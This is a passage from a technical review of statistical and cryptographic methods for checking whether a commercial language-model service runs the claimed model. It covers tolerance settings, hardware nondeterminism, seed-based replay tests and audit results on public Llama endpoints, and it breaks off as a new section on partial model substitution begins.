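The tolerance is even looser for rare actions, because total variation distance measures absolute differences in probability. A change from 20% to 22% has the same distance, 0.02, as a change from 1% to 3%. The first is minor for most purposes, but the second triples the rate, which could matter a great deal if the action is deleting a customer's records. If the claimed model produced odd characters in one of every 100,000 replies, a service could produce them in one of every 50 and stay within a tolerance of 0.02.

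A larger tolerance ε also reduces what a verifier can learn from any one action. Saha and Ramdas show that their upper cut-off never exceeds 1/ε − 1. The cut-off is at most 49 at ε = 0.02 and at most 19 at ε = 0.05, where a single action can no longer raise the evidence from 1 to 20. If one rare action is important, the verifier should test its rate separately, against a limit such as 1.5%.

### Choosing ε

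None of these papers measures ε for a language model. The verifier can estimate it by running the claimed model on the same situations with each permitted combination of hardware and software, then comparing the probabilities. The proof requires the error to stay within ε in every situation the agent meets, so an average distance isn't enough. Yuan and colleagues recorded two sets of word probabilities that were about 0.03 apart, but only for one word in one answer.

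If the reference is estimated from samples, ε also has to cover sampling error. With 1,000 local runs, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for an estimated rate of 1% and 1.3 points for a rate of 20%. If there is a 1% chance that the chosen ε is too small, the false-accusation rate is at most α plus one percentage point.

The verifier should fix ε before looking at the log, or report the result for a range of values. For example, if the simple agent escalated 80 of 200 requests, the verifier can use the e-values from the table to reject at every tolerance up to about 0.117. They can then state with 95% confidence that the service is more than 0.117 from the reference, and the operator and its customers can argue about whether an honest error could be that large.

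Choosing a larger ε to be safe can greatly increase how much data a test needs, even if the change in ε is small. In one example from Vallinayagam and colleagues, the reference never takes a certain action, while the substitute takes it twice in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves almost identically. At ε = 0.00005, the action is still strong evidence of a substitute. At ε = 0.0001, an honest agent and a substitute could both take it once in 10,000 times, so the verifier has to rely on the tiny remaining differences. By their formula, this requires about 43 times as much data as at ε = 0.00005.

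Setting ε too low can be worse. In the same family of examples, when the true error is slightly larger than ε, the probability that Huber's test picks the wrong hypothesis can approach one as the log grows.

These cases are extreme. According to the paper, a tolerance of up to one ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies increases the data requirement by at most a constant factor. To compute this distance, take the difference between the square roots of the probabilities the two policies give each action, square it, and sum over all actions. In the refund example, one ninth of the distance is 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.02 is well within the limit. For the agents that escalate 20% and 40% of requests, the limit is only 0.005.

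### From tokens to whole actions

A small error per token can become a large error per action, because an agent may write hundreds of tokens before it acts. If each token's distribution is within ε of the reference, whatever came before, the distribution of a text of n tokens is within

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens, this limit is 0.39. A verifier that used a tolerance of 0.39 for the whole text would miss most substitutes, because few differ enough from the claimed model.

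The real distance may be much smaller, depending on where the errors fall. Suppose the reference gives each of two tokens a probability of 50% at every step, and the operator's version gives them 50.1% and 49.9%. After 500 independent steps, the two distributions of texts are only about 0.018 apart. If the operator's version instead has a 0.1% chance at each step of producing a token that the reference never produces, the distance reaches 0.39. The total variation distance per token is 0.001 in both cases, so it does not determine how quickly differences build up over many observations. This is why Vallinayagam and colleagues use Hellinger distance to calculate how much data a test needs.

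If the verifier has the full text and can compute each token's probability under both models, they can apply the truncated ratio, with the smaller ε, to each token. Tokens on which the two models differ too little contribute a factor of 1, and the rest can still provide evidence. This method fails at temperature zero, where rounding alone can produce a distance of 1.

If the log contains only final actions, the verifier can instead run the claimed model many times on each permitted setup and compare how often it takes each action. The distance between the distributions of actions is never larger than the distance between the distributions of texts, and it can be much smaller because different texts often lead to the same action.

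## When no candidate policy is exactly right: relative fit and tolerance

Huber's test protects an operator whose behavior is close to the reference. But an honest operator's behavior can also be far from every candidate policy, for example because nobody told the verifier about one of the operator's system prompts. The split likelihood ratio test has no guarantee in this case. It can even fail at the easier task of finding the candidate policy closest to the operator's behavior.

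### A nearly fair coin and two wrong candidates

Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, illustrate the failure with a coin that lands heads just over half the time. The statistician allows only two candidates, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that does so 75% of the time. In an audit, these two rates could be the refund agent's escalation rates under two approved system prompts, while the real agent runs under a third prompt and escalates just over half of requests.

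The 75% candidate is slightly closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a sound method should rule it out at most 5% of the time. With 100 actions in each half, the split test rules it out about 19% of the time, and this probability approaches 25% as the log grows. Park and colleagues prove that it exceeds one eighth for any long enough log. The error arises because the test picks the candidate that better fits the estimation half, which is the 25% candidate almost half the time. In the evaluation half, each approval multiplies the ratio of the 25% candidate to the 75% candidate by 3, and each escalation divides it by 3. The test rules out the 75% candidate when this ratio passes 20, which happens once approvals outnumber escalations by three.

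The likelihood ratio is not an e-value here because its average factor per action is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1.67, which is greater than 1. The threshold for its logarithm stays at 3.0 nats, while random swings in the logarithm grow with the square root of the number of actions.

Park and colleagues fix this with a threshold that grows at the same rate. For 100 actions, the threshold is about 18 nats, so approvals must outnumber escalations by at least 17. That happens about 4% of the time when a nearly fair coin decides each action. In one of their simulations, 5% of 1,000 observations came from a much wider bell curve than the model allowed. The split test kept the closest candidate in 90% of runs, below the intended 95%. The classical likelihood ratio test kept it in 59%, and the new test in 98%.

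### Operators who mix configurations

A set of policies is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Wasserman and colleagues had already shown that if the estimated policy comes from a convex set, the split test rules out the member closest to the true policy at most 5% of the time, even if the true policy lies outside the set.

The proof starts from the closest member, P̃, and mixes in a little of any other member P. The mixture is still in the set, so it cannot be closer to the truth than P̃, and its average log-likelihood cannot be higher. As the share of P rises from zero, the average log-likelihood changes at a rate of

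(average of P/P̃ under the true policy) − 1.

This rate therefore cannot be positive, and the average of P/P̃ is at most one. For example, suppose the set contains every escalation rate from 25% to 75%, and the agent escalates 80% of requests. The closest member, P̃, is 75%. If P is 25%, the average of P/P̃ is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 3 ≈ 0.87.

An operator might choose at random between two approved prompts for each request. If the prompts give escalation rates of 25% and 75% and the operator uses them equally often, the agent escalates half of all requests. A list of the two policies doesn't include this 50% policy, but the convex set does, so the ordinary 5% guarantee applies. If the operator instead alternates on a schedule or keeps changing the temperature, the numeraire still gives a valid test.

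The drawback is that the set now also includes a substitute that escalates half of these requests. Testing a second kind of request may reveal it. Suppose the agent escalates 10% of the second kind under one prompt and 90% under the other. An operator who uses the two prompts equally often would then escalate half of each kind. A substitute that escalates 50% of the first kind and 20% of the second would fall outside the set, unless the operator is allowed to choose the prompt based on the kind of request.

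Convexity does not protect an operator whose unlisted prompt leads to 80% escalation. If the verifier's estimate can lie outside the set, the verifier will correctly find that 80% fits the log better than any rate from 25% to 75%, and will eventually reject every rate in that range.

### Testing which candidate is closer

Park and colleagues build their method from tests of relative fit. The null hypothesis of such a test is that one candidate policy is at least as close to the true policy as another. Neither candidate has to be correct.

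1. Use the estimation half of the log to pick a candidate that seems close to the truth.
2. On the evaluation half, test each candidate against the one picked. The null hypothesis is that the candidate being tested is at least as close to the truth.
3. Keep every candidate that the tests do not reject.

The closest candidate is at least as close as whichever one the verifier picked, so its null hypothesis is true and its test rejects that hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The other tests cannot affect whether the closest candidate stays in the set, so the verifier doesn't have to correct for the number of tests.

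Which candidate policy is closest to the agent depends on how the verifier measures distance. Suppose one candidate never deletes a customer's records, a second deletes them in half of its actions, and the agent deletes them once in 100,000 actions. The agent's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first candidate is infinite, because that candidate gives zero probability to something the agent does, so the second candidate counts as closest. Under Hellinger distance, the first candidate is closer as long as deletions make up less than about 15% of the agent's actions.

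Hellinger distance is harder to estimate from a log. Park and colleagues take the square root u of each action's likelihood ratio and use

(u − 1)/√(1 + u²),

which always lies between −1 and 1. An action with a likelihood ratio of 50 contributes 0.85, and one with a ratio of 5,000 contributes only 0.99. As in Huber's test, no rare action can outweigh the rest of the log.

In exchange, the guarantee becomes approximate. For a long log, the retained set has about a 95% chance of containing a candidate whose Hellinger distance from the truth is at most 2.41 times the best candidate's. This is nearly as good as finding the best candidate if that candidate is very close to the truth, but it may be uninformative if even the best candidate is poor. In the example with deleted records, both candidates satisfy the guarantee once the agent deletes records more than about 5% of the time.

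### Why the closest candidate does not settle honesty

Some honest configuration will always be the closest match to a service, even if the service runs a different model. So a verifier who learns which approved prompt fits best still doesn't know whether the operator used any approved prompt. For example, LLMmap matched two resellers' GPT-5 to a far smaller model, but possibly only because its list had no better profile.

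A more useful question is whether the agent's behavior is closer to the honest policies or to the suspected substitutes. Park and colleagues give a test for this too. The verifier picks the best-fitting substitute on the estimation half and the best-fitting honest policy on the evaluation half, then computes the average log-likelihood ratio between them. If the log-likelihood ratio for one action can vary over a range of at most R, the verifier rejects when the average over n actions exceeds

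R × √(log(1/α)/(2n)).

The simple agent escalates 20% of requests and the substitute escalates 40%. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, an agent is closer to the claimed model than to the substitute if it escalates less than 29.3% of requests. If an honest operator's unlisted software raises the rate to 25%, the relative test flags the operator at most 5% of the time for any log length fixed in advance. An ordinary likelihood ratio test that checks after every action would flag the same operator with a probability between 20% and 27%. However, the relative test needs more data to detect the substitute, because the average reaches the threshold at about 132 actions, compared with 29 for the ordinary ratio.

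The 29.3% boundary also acts as a tolerance that nobody chose. An operator could send 46% of requests to the substitute and still be closer to the claimed model. But an honest operator whose unlisted prompt raises the rate to 50% is closer to the substitute, and will be wrongly flagged as deviating if the log is long.

### Allowing behavior to shift by a stated amount

A verifier can instead choose the tolerance explicitly. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) considers a regulator who has certified a model and wants to check that the deployed service still behaves like it. The regulator can sample from both but doesn't need the probability of any reply. A scoring function gives each reply a number from 0 to 1, such as how toxic it is, and the null hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores are at most ε apart.

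For each prompt, the verifier gets a score b from the certified model and a score b′ from the current service. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The evidence is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the services as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. The factor is therefore an e-value, and the verifier may check the evidence after every batch.

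In the refund example, the score can be 1 for an escalation and 0 for an approval. With no tolerance, the best network multiplies the evidence by 1.45 when only the current service escalates a request and by 0.55 when only the certified model does. Evidence against the substitute grows by 0.047 nats per request, so it reaches the threshold after about 64 requests. A tolerance of 0.02 reduces that growth by 0.02 nats per request, which raises the number of requests needed to about 110.

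At a tolerance above 0.047, the evidence stops growing, even though the distance between the two services is almost 0.2. A substitute can therefore be well outside the tolerance and still go undetected. The proof that the test eventually detects a deviation doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the logarithm of the evidence keeps growing after the subtraction.

With ε set to zero, Richter and colleagues tested three open models against versions they retrained on unsafe replies. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed version in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test wrongly found a difference in fewer than 5% of runs. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 24 runs per model.

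They then set the tolerance by measuring how far a change that they considered acceptable moved the scores:

| Behavior and model | Acceptable change | Resulting tolerance | Deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | Different sampling settings | 0.0038 | Five versions retrained on unrelated tasks | Rejected all five in every run of 4,000 samples |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.0072 | Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model | Rejected in nearly every run within 100 samples |
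| Translation, Llama 3 70B | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.0604 | Aya-23-35B | No rejection within 600 samples |

The sampling settings changed substantially, with the temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.2, a tighter cutoff for unlikely tokens and a higher limit on reply length. But this moved toxicity scores less than retraining did, so a single tolerance could separate the two kinds of change.

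The 70B model showed no such gap. Adding examples to the prompt raised its average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, while the other company's model scored 0.123. A tolerance wide enough to allow the new prompt also let a different model go undetected, at least for 600 samples.

The tolerance is hard to measure. A trained network finds only part of the largest possible difference, and the estimated distances for some retrained models kept rising as Richter and colleagues added data, up to their whole dataset. A verifier who measures an acceptable change on a small sample may therefore set ε below that change's true distance, and the 5% guarantee then doesn't cover an operator who makes the change.

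### Including harmless rewordings in the null hypothesis

The verifier can list examples of changes that should not matter instead of choosing a distance. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 replies to each question, the share of "yes" answers was 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other. A caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not explain the whole gap. A test of equality will reject with enough data, although few people would think the question had changed.

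Their null hypothesis is that the new question's "yes" rate lies within the range produced by a set of harmless rewordings. The verifier samples m rewordings from the set, asks each one r times, and computes

T = smallest gap between the new question's "yes" rate and that of any sampled rewording.

The verifier rejects if T exceeds a threshold ε. This resembles Berger's rule, because to reject, the new question has to differ from every sampled rewording. But here the verifier must estimate the honest rates and sees only some of them.

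Sampling too few rewordings leads to false accusations. Suppose honest rates are spread evenly over an interval of width w. Even if the new question's rate is at one end of the interval, each sampled rewording has a probability of at least ε/w of landing within ε of it. The chance that all m miss is at most

(1 − ε/w)^m.

For an interval 20 percentage points wide and a threshold of 2 points, 29 rewordings bring this below 5%. But more rewordings also make it more likely that an estimation error will bring one of them close to a real deviation, so each needs more repeats.

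Acharyya and colleagues built 72 versions of the Fisher question by varying Fisher's title, the form of his name and the verb, and by allowing "biostatistician" for "statistician". Their test then largely stopped rejecting the version with dots. It still detected a change to "eugenicist", and with enough replies it detected "geneticist" too.

The test needed two million replies to pass the procedure's validity check at a 10% false-accusation rate. In one example with five million replies, the procedure selected 26 rewordings, 192,307 replies to each, and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points. It accepted these settings because it checks a weaker condition than the paper's theorem states, but the theorem limits their false-accusation rate only to 11.9%. The theorem also assumes evenly spread rates, but the measured rates were not evenly spread. Generating about 20 million replies for the experiments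 cost roughly $200 on one processor, using a small model and one-word answers. An audit of a large commercial agent would cost far more.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026), a follow-up, shows why repeats cannot replace rewordings. Ten models played shoppers who said whether they would buy a product. The test compared two sets of messages, both about sneakers, so any rejection of the null hypothesis of no difference was false. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each set. With 50 shoppers, five wordings per set and five repeats, it falsely rejected in 35% to 71% of trials for the nine models that did not always answer "yes".

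The sign test treats the shoppers as independent, but an unusual wording pushes many of them in the same direction. Helm and Priebe instead average over the shoppers to get one difference per pair of wordings, then compare the overall difference with the differences they get after randomly swapping the two labels within each pair. This test falsely rejected in 2% to 7% of trials. A verifier who runs 50 refund cases under the same five prompts should likewise count the cases as five pieces of evidence about the prompts, not 50.

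New wordings also add more power than extra repeats. A test to tell sneakers from boots, using the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model and 50 shoppers, had 49% power with five wordings and 20 repeats of each, and 100% power with 20 wordings and five repeats of each.

### When honest changes are larger than deviations

A single tolerance works only if every honest change moves behavior less than the deviations the verifier wants to catch. Suppose the refund agent escalates 20% of requests under one approved prompt and 50% under another, while the substitute escalates 40%. Measured from the 20% reference, the honest change is 0.3 and the deviation is 0.2. A tolerance of 0.3 lets the substitute pass, and any smaller tolerance will, given enough data, flag an honest operator who uses the second prompt. More data cannot fix this, because a null hypothesis defined by distance from the 20% reference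 cannot include the honest change without also including the substitute.

The verifier can do better by listing both prompts and allowing a small error around each. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the honest rates run from 17% to 23% and from 47% to 53%. The substitute's 40% rate is outside both ranges, and the evidence against it reaches the threshold after about 300 actions. This works only if the operator uses one prompt throughout, because a mixture of the two can also produce a 40% rate.

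The verifier can also measure a different behavior. In Richter and colleagues' experiment, sampling settings barely changed toxicity scores, while worked examples in the prompt changed the 70B model's translation scores a great deal. A verifier who expects operators to change their prompts should look for a score that depends on the model but hardly on the prompt. Each model has to be checked separately, because the same kind of prompt change produced a tolerance eight times as large for the 70B model as for the 8B model.

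These measurements don't determine which changes an operator is allowed to make. Acharyya and colleagues decided that "biostatistician" was harmless and "geneticist" was not, and Richter and colleagues decided that a temperature of 1.2 was acceptable. For a commercial service, the operator's claim should state which changes are allowed. If the operator promised a fixed prompt, changing the prompt is a deviation even when it has very little effect on behavior. The verifier has to allow for large changes in behavior if the operator promised only the model, and the test will then have less statistical power.

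The verifier should also report the size of the shift, so that others can apply a different tolerance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that computes that size separately from the p-value.

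## Replaying outputs with a shared random seed when the arithmetic differs

The tests so far need long logs because an honest agent's choices vary at random. But a computer generates that randomness by formula from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same random numbers. A verifier who has the weights and knows the operator's prompt, sampling settings and seed can rerun the model and work out which token it should have chosen at each step. A single wrong token would expose a deviation if both sides' arithmetic agreed exactly, but the arithmetic rarely does, so the verifier has to know how much disagreement an honest operator can produce.

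### Why the same model gives different answers

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1,230 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model rounds like this thousands of times for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of additions changes between runs mainly because the batch size changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server handles together. Kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, which a verifier can't see. A common explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores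 finish at unpredictable times, but this is not the main cause. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

The company then asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

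Hardware also affects outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). These large differences start with rare single-token mismatches. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two runs almost always agree on the next token if their text so far is the same. Most of the divergence comes after the first mismatch, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

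### Making the arithmetic identical

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical with these kernels, but a test workload took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the average slowdown to 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and added seeded sampling, so replies also repeat exactly at temperatures above zero. LMSYS still recommended the feature mainly for debugging.

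These kernels give identical results only on the same type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) compared 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs and found no difference in any bit, but scores on an older A100 differed by about one part in ten million. It therefore proposes a separate group of verifiers for each type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* restricts the arithmetic to operations that every type of GPU rounds in the same way.

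An operator who adopts such a system makes the verifier's job simple, because the null hypothesis allows only one exact reply and the verifier can reject the hypothesis if the reply differs at all. But most operators mix processors and serving software, and few will accept a slowdown of a third for an audit.

### Differences that only look like arithmetic

Some differences between two copies of a model have causes other than rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five popular serving programs and compared the results with those from Hugging Face's Transformers library. They held the weights, the GPU, the 16-bit format and the prompts fixed, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9%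 with Ollama.

Two default settings explained much of that gap. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalized repeated tokens, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) found the same pattern in two interfaces to a single library. Their results differed significantly in 2 of 33 comparisons when their settings matched and in up to 19 when they used default settings.

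Rounding still affected scores after Pape and colleagues had aligned the settings. Ollama normally reuses stored computation for the start of a prompt, which changes the order in which numbers are added and so the rounding. Disabling this reuse changed the DeepSeek model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points, or seven questions. No single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores.

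Only the rounding errors call for a tolerance. A verifier who knows about a repetition penalty can simply copy it.

### Scoring a token that doesn't match

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a test called Token-DiFR that tolerates rounding and assumes everything else is known. It relies on the way most serving programs pick a token, the Gumbel-Max method:

1. The model gives each possible token a score.
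2. The seed produces a random number for each token, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.
3. The program multiplies each random number by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total.

Over many seeds, this gives every token exactly the probability it should have at that temperature. With one known seed, nothing random is left.

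Take the refund agent with scores of 2 for approving, 1 for asking for details and 0 for escalating. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces −0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The totals are 1.5, 1.7 and 0.3, so the agent should ask for details. If the log shows something else, the verifier computes

gap = (highest total) − (total of the choice in the log).

A matching choice has a gap of zero, an approval has a gap of 0.2, and an escalation has a gap of 1.4. A fairly small error in the scores could explain the approval, but explaining the escalation would take an error seven times as large.

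The gap also helps at temperature zero, where no usable tolerance in total variation distance covers the two runs that chose "know" and "have". If the verifier's copy gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, the verifier would score the operator's "have" at log(49.75/43.91), or 0.12. The test would then treat "have" as a small mismatch instead of an impossible output.

The verifier feeds the operator's whole reply through their own copy of the model and checks each token given the operator's earlier tokens. A mismatch at token 103 therefore doesn't affect the comparison at token 104, whereas a newly generated reply might diverge after one mismatch. The check is also quick, because a model can process existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

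Suppose the claimed model escalates 20% of refund requests and the substitute escalates 40%. When both use the same random numbers, they choose differently on exactly 20% of requests, which is the total variation distance between them. If rounding changes at most 2% of an honest agent's choices, each mismatch multiplies the evidence against the substitute by 0.2/0.02 = 10, and each match multiplies it by 0.8/0.98 ≈ 0.82. The evidence reaches 20 after about 10 actions, compared with 37 for a test with the same tolerance and no seed.

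### From gaps to a verdict

Karvonen and colleagues clip large gaps, average all the gaps over a batch of tokens, and reject if the average is above a threshold. Clipping prevents a single token from deciding the verdict, which is also why Huber truncated likelihood ratios. Without it, a token that the verifier's sampling cutoffs rule out would have an infinite gap and push the average above any threshold. The clipping point is a high percentile of the gaps in honest runs, often the 99.9th. A good choice could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

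The threshold comes from trusted runs. Karvonen and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts on two types of GPU, using either one or four GPUs, and with two serving programs, vLLM and Hugging Face. They then replayed them all on a single H200 GPU with vLLM. The table shows the share of tokens that matched. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of its network.

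| How the operator ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the verifier | 99% | 99.9% |
| Four H200 GPUs | 99% | 98% |
| One A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 99% |
| Intermediate results stored in 8 bits | 97% | 96% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The paper reports an honest match rate of over 98%, which holds for Llama but not for every honest way of running the Qwen model. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because one token often has nearly all the probability, so the test needs hundreds or thousands of tokens.

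For the Qwen model with 4-bit weights, 300 tokens were enough for an AUC of 0.9993. AUC is the probability that a deviating batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With at most 1% of honest batches allowed to fail, the corresponding figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. Under the same limit, detecting 8-bit storage of intermediate results took between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens.

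These batches consisted of tokens drawn at random from all the replies. Tokens from one reply share a subject and a style, so averages over a few long replies may vary more than averages over these batches. A verifier who audits individual replies should recalibrate the threshold on whole replies, or the false-accusation rate could exceed 1%.

### What pooling trusted hardware hides

An operator might not disclose its hardware, so Karvonen and colleagues pooled the honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs into one null distribution. The test lost almost no power for the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it could no longer detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Even with 10,000 tokens, it did no better than chance at a 1% false-accusation rate.

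The test fails because an honest operator's outputs on an A100 differ from the verifier's on about 3% of tokens, while those of an operator who raises the temperature on an H200 differ on only about 1%. Any threshold loose enough to pass the honest operator also passes the one who raised the temperature. When the verifier's setup matched the operator's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the higher temperature.

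The average negative log-probability of the tokens is a simpler statistic that needs no seed, and it did detect the temperature change in the pooled setting. But an operator with a 4-bit model can evade this test by lowering the temperature until the average looks right. Token-DiFR still caught operators who did this.

A pooled threshold also doesn't protect every honest operator equally. If four setups have equal weight in the pool and 1% of all honest batches fail, every failure could come from the noisiest setup, which would then fail 4% of the time. Berger's rule would keep each setup's rate at or below 1%. A verifier with both types of GPU could replay the log on each and reject only if both replays fail. This should retain more power than pooling, since an honest operator's log would closely match one of the two replays, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test it.

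Someone must also decide which setups belong in the pool. Hugging Face's software ran the genuine Qwen weights, yet its average gap across tokens the cutoffs kept was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights under vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main pool because its behavior differed about as much as 8-bit storage did. When they included it, 8-bit storage became hard to detect too. They say users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable, and an operator who serves the right weights through Hugging Face would want to know that decision before the audit.

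### Five Llama services

The verifier needs no seed at temperature zero, so Karvonen and colleagues could try the test on public services. In November 2025 they sent 2,000 prompts to five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and scored about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they scored local copies of the model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Groq's score lay between those of the 16-bit copy and a copy that stored intermediate results in 8 bits, close to what the company advertised. Silicon Flow's score was similar to that of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were farther from the reference. At Cerebras and DeepInfra, the researchers found an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the distance.

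Comparing a service with several references is useful because a test against the 16-bit copy alone would have flagged Silicon Flow, which had told its customers the truth. A dishonest operator could pass this kind of check by serving the genuine model only at temperature zero.

### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

Token-DiFR requires the weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the operator do the replay and prove the result. The operator first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full-precision model. With each reply, it also sends a fingerprint of the underlying scores, so it can't change them later. The verifier poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. A protected part of the operator's processor then recomputes the scores in 32-bit arithmetic, using the same tokens,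 and reports how far the resulting probabilities are from the original ones.

The verifier flags a request if the total variation distance exceeds a set threshold at too many of its tokens. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7% in 8-bit runs, and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B had written the reply. Although these rates are far apart, a single request contains few tokens with large distances, and the thresholds are strict. The test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit requests, depending on the model and the type of question, and between 42% and 99% of requests that a smaller model had answered.

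A low detection rate is enough if the verifier checks many requests. Guo and colleagues suggest checking 3,000 a day and rejecting the operator if four or more are flagged. An operator who runs everything in 8 bits would get about 39 flags a day even at the lowest detection rate. An operator who cheats on a tenth of requests, with a 1% chance of detection each time, would average three flags a day. That operator would fail on about 35% of days and have about a two-in-a-million chance of passing every day for a month.

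The plan depends on a very low false-accusation rate. Guo and colleagues estimate that it is below 1 in 100,000 per request, which gives an honest operator less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on any day. Their experiments covered only thousands of honest requests, and the test flagged none of them, so they estimated the rate by fitting a curve from extreme value theory to the largest honest results and extending it to the threshold.

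Without the fitted curve, seeing no false flags in 3,000 requests would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an honest operator would also expect three flags a day and would fail as often as the one who cheats on a tenth of requests. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 directly would take about 300,000 honest requests without a flag. The estimate also depends on the verifier's thresholds. Setting them to detect slightly more cheating raised it to 6 in 100,000 for one model.

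All the honest runs used the same type of GPU and the same serving software, so the experiments do not show whether the rate holds on other machines. The setup procedure partly addresses this, because the operator calibrates the thresholds by running its own deployed model, but the operator would have to recalibrate after changing hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) instead calculates how far rounding could move each result under a stated number format. This bound doesn't depend on a sample of honest runs, but the paper checked it on two small models and one type of GPU, and did not test real 8-bit services.

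### When the unknown is a setting

Both methods assume that rounding is the only reason an honest operator's output would differ from the verifier's replay. Karvonen and colleagues' null hypothesis fixes the weights, number format, temperature, cutoffs and seed, and the verifier must also know the full prompt. An operator who honestly uses a different value for any of these looks like one who has deviated.

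When the verifier assumes the wrong temperature, a replay test wrongly flags the operator sooner than an ordinary test does. Suppose the simple refund agent runs at temperature 2 while the verifier assumes 1. With a shared seed, the agent's output and the verifier's replay differ on 13.3% of requests, and a replay test that allows 2% flags the operator after about 23 actions. The ordinary likelihood ratio test takes about 76 actions, even with no tolerance.

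Small details of the sampler can have the same effect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Ollama skips the random draw when the cutoff leaves only one possible token. A verifier whose software draws a number anyway will be one random number ahead from then on, and the rest of the reply will look as though the operator had used the wrong seed. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, requires the operator to record how it chose each token.

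Karvonen and colleagues recommend that services adopt a common sampler and let customers set the seed. Their second test, Activation-DiFR, needs neither. The operator sends a compressed copy of the model's internal values, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the verifier still needs the prompt, and matching values show only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it generated the words.

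A verifier who knows the seed but not the temperature is in a better position, because one pass through the model gives the scores needed to replay the choices at every temperature on a list. The verifier rejects only if all the temperatures fail. Each additional system prompt requires another pass, which is practical for a short list. If the operator discloses neither its prompt nor its seed, the verifier is limited to tests that use only the text.

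## Twenty-six honest endpoints with undocumented settings

Many commercial services return only text, and their operators disclose few of their settings. *API-TAIL*, a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for such services. The verifier has the claimed model's weights and sends ordinary requests, but does not assume that the operator uses the requested temperature. The test looks for partial substitution, in which the operator answers, say, one request in ten with a cheaper model and charges full price for all of them.

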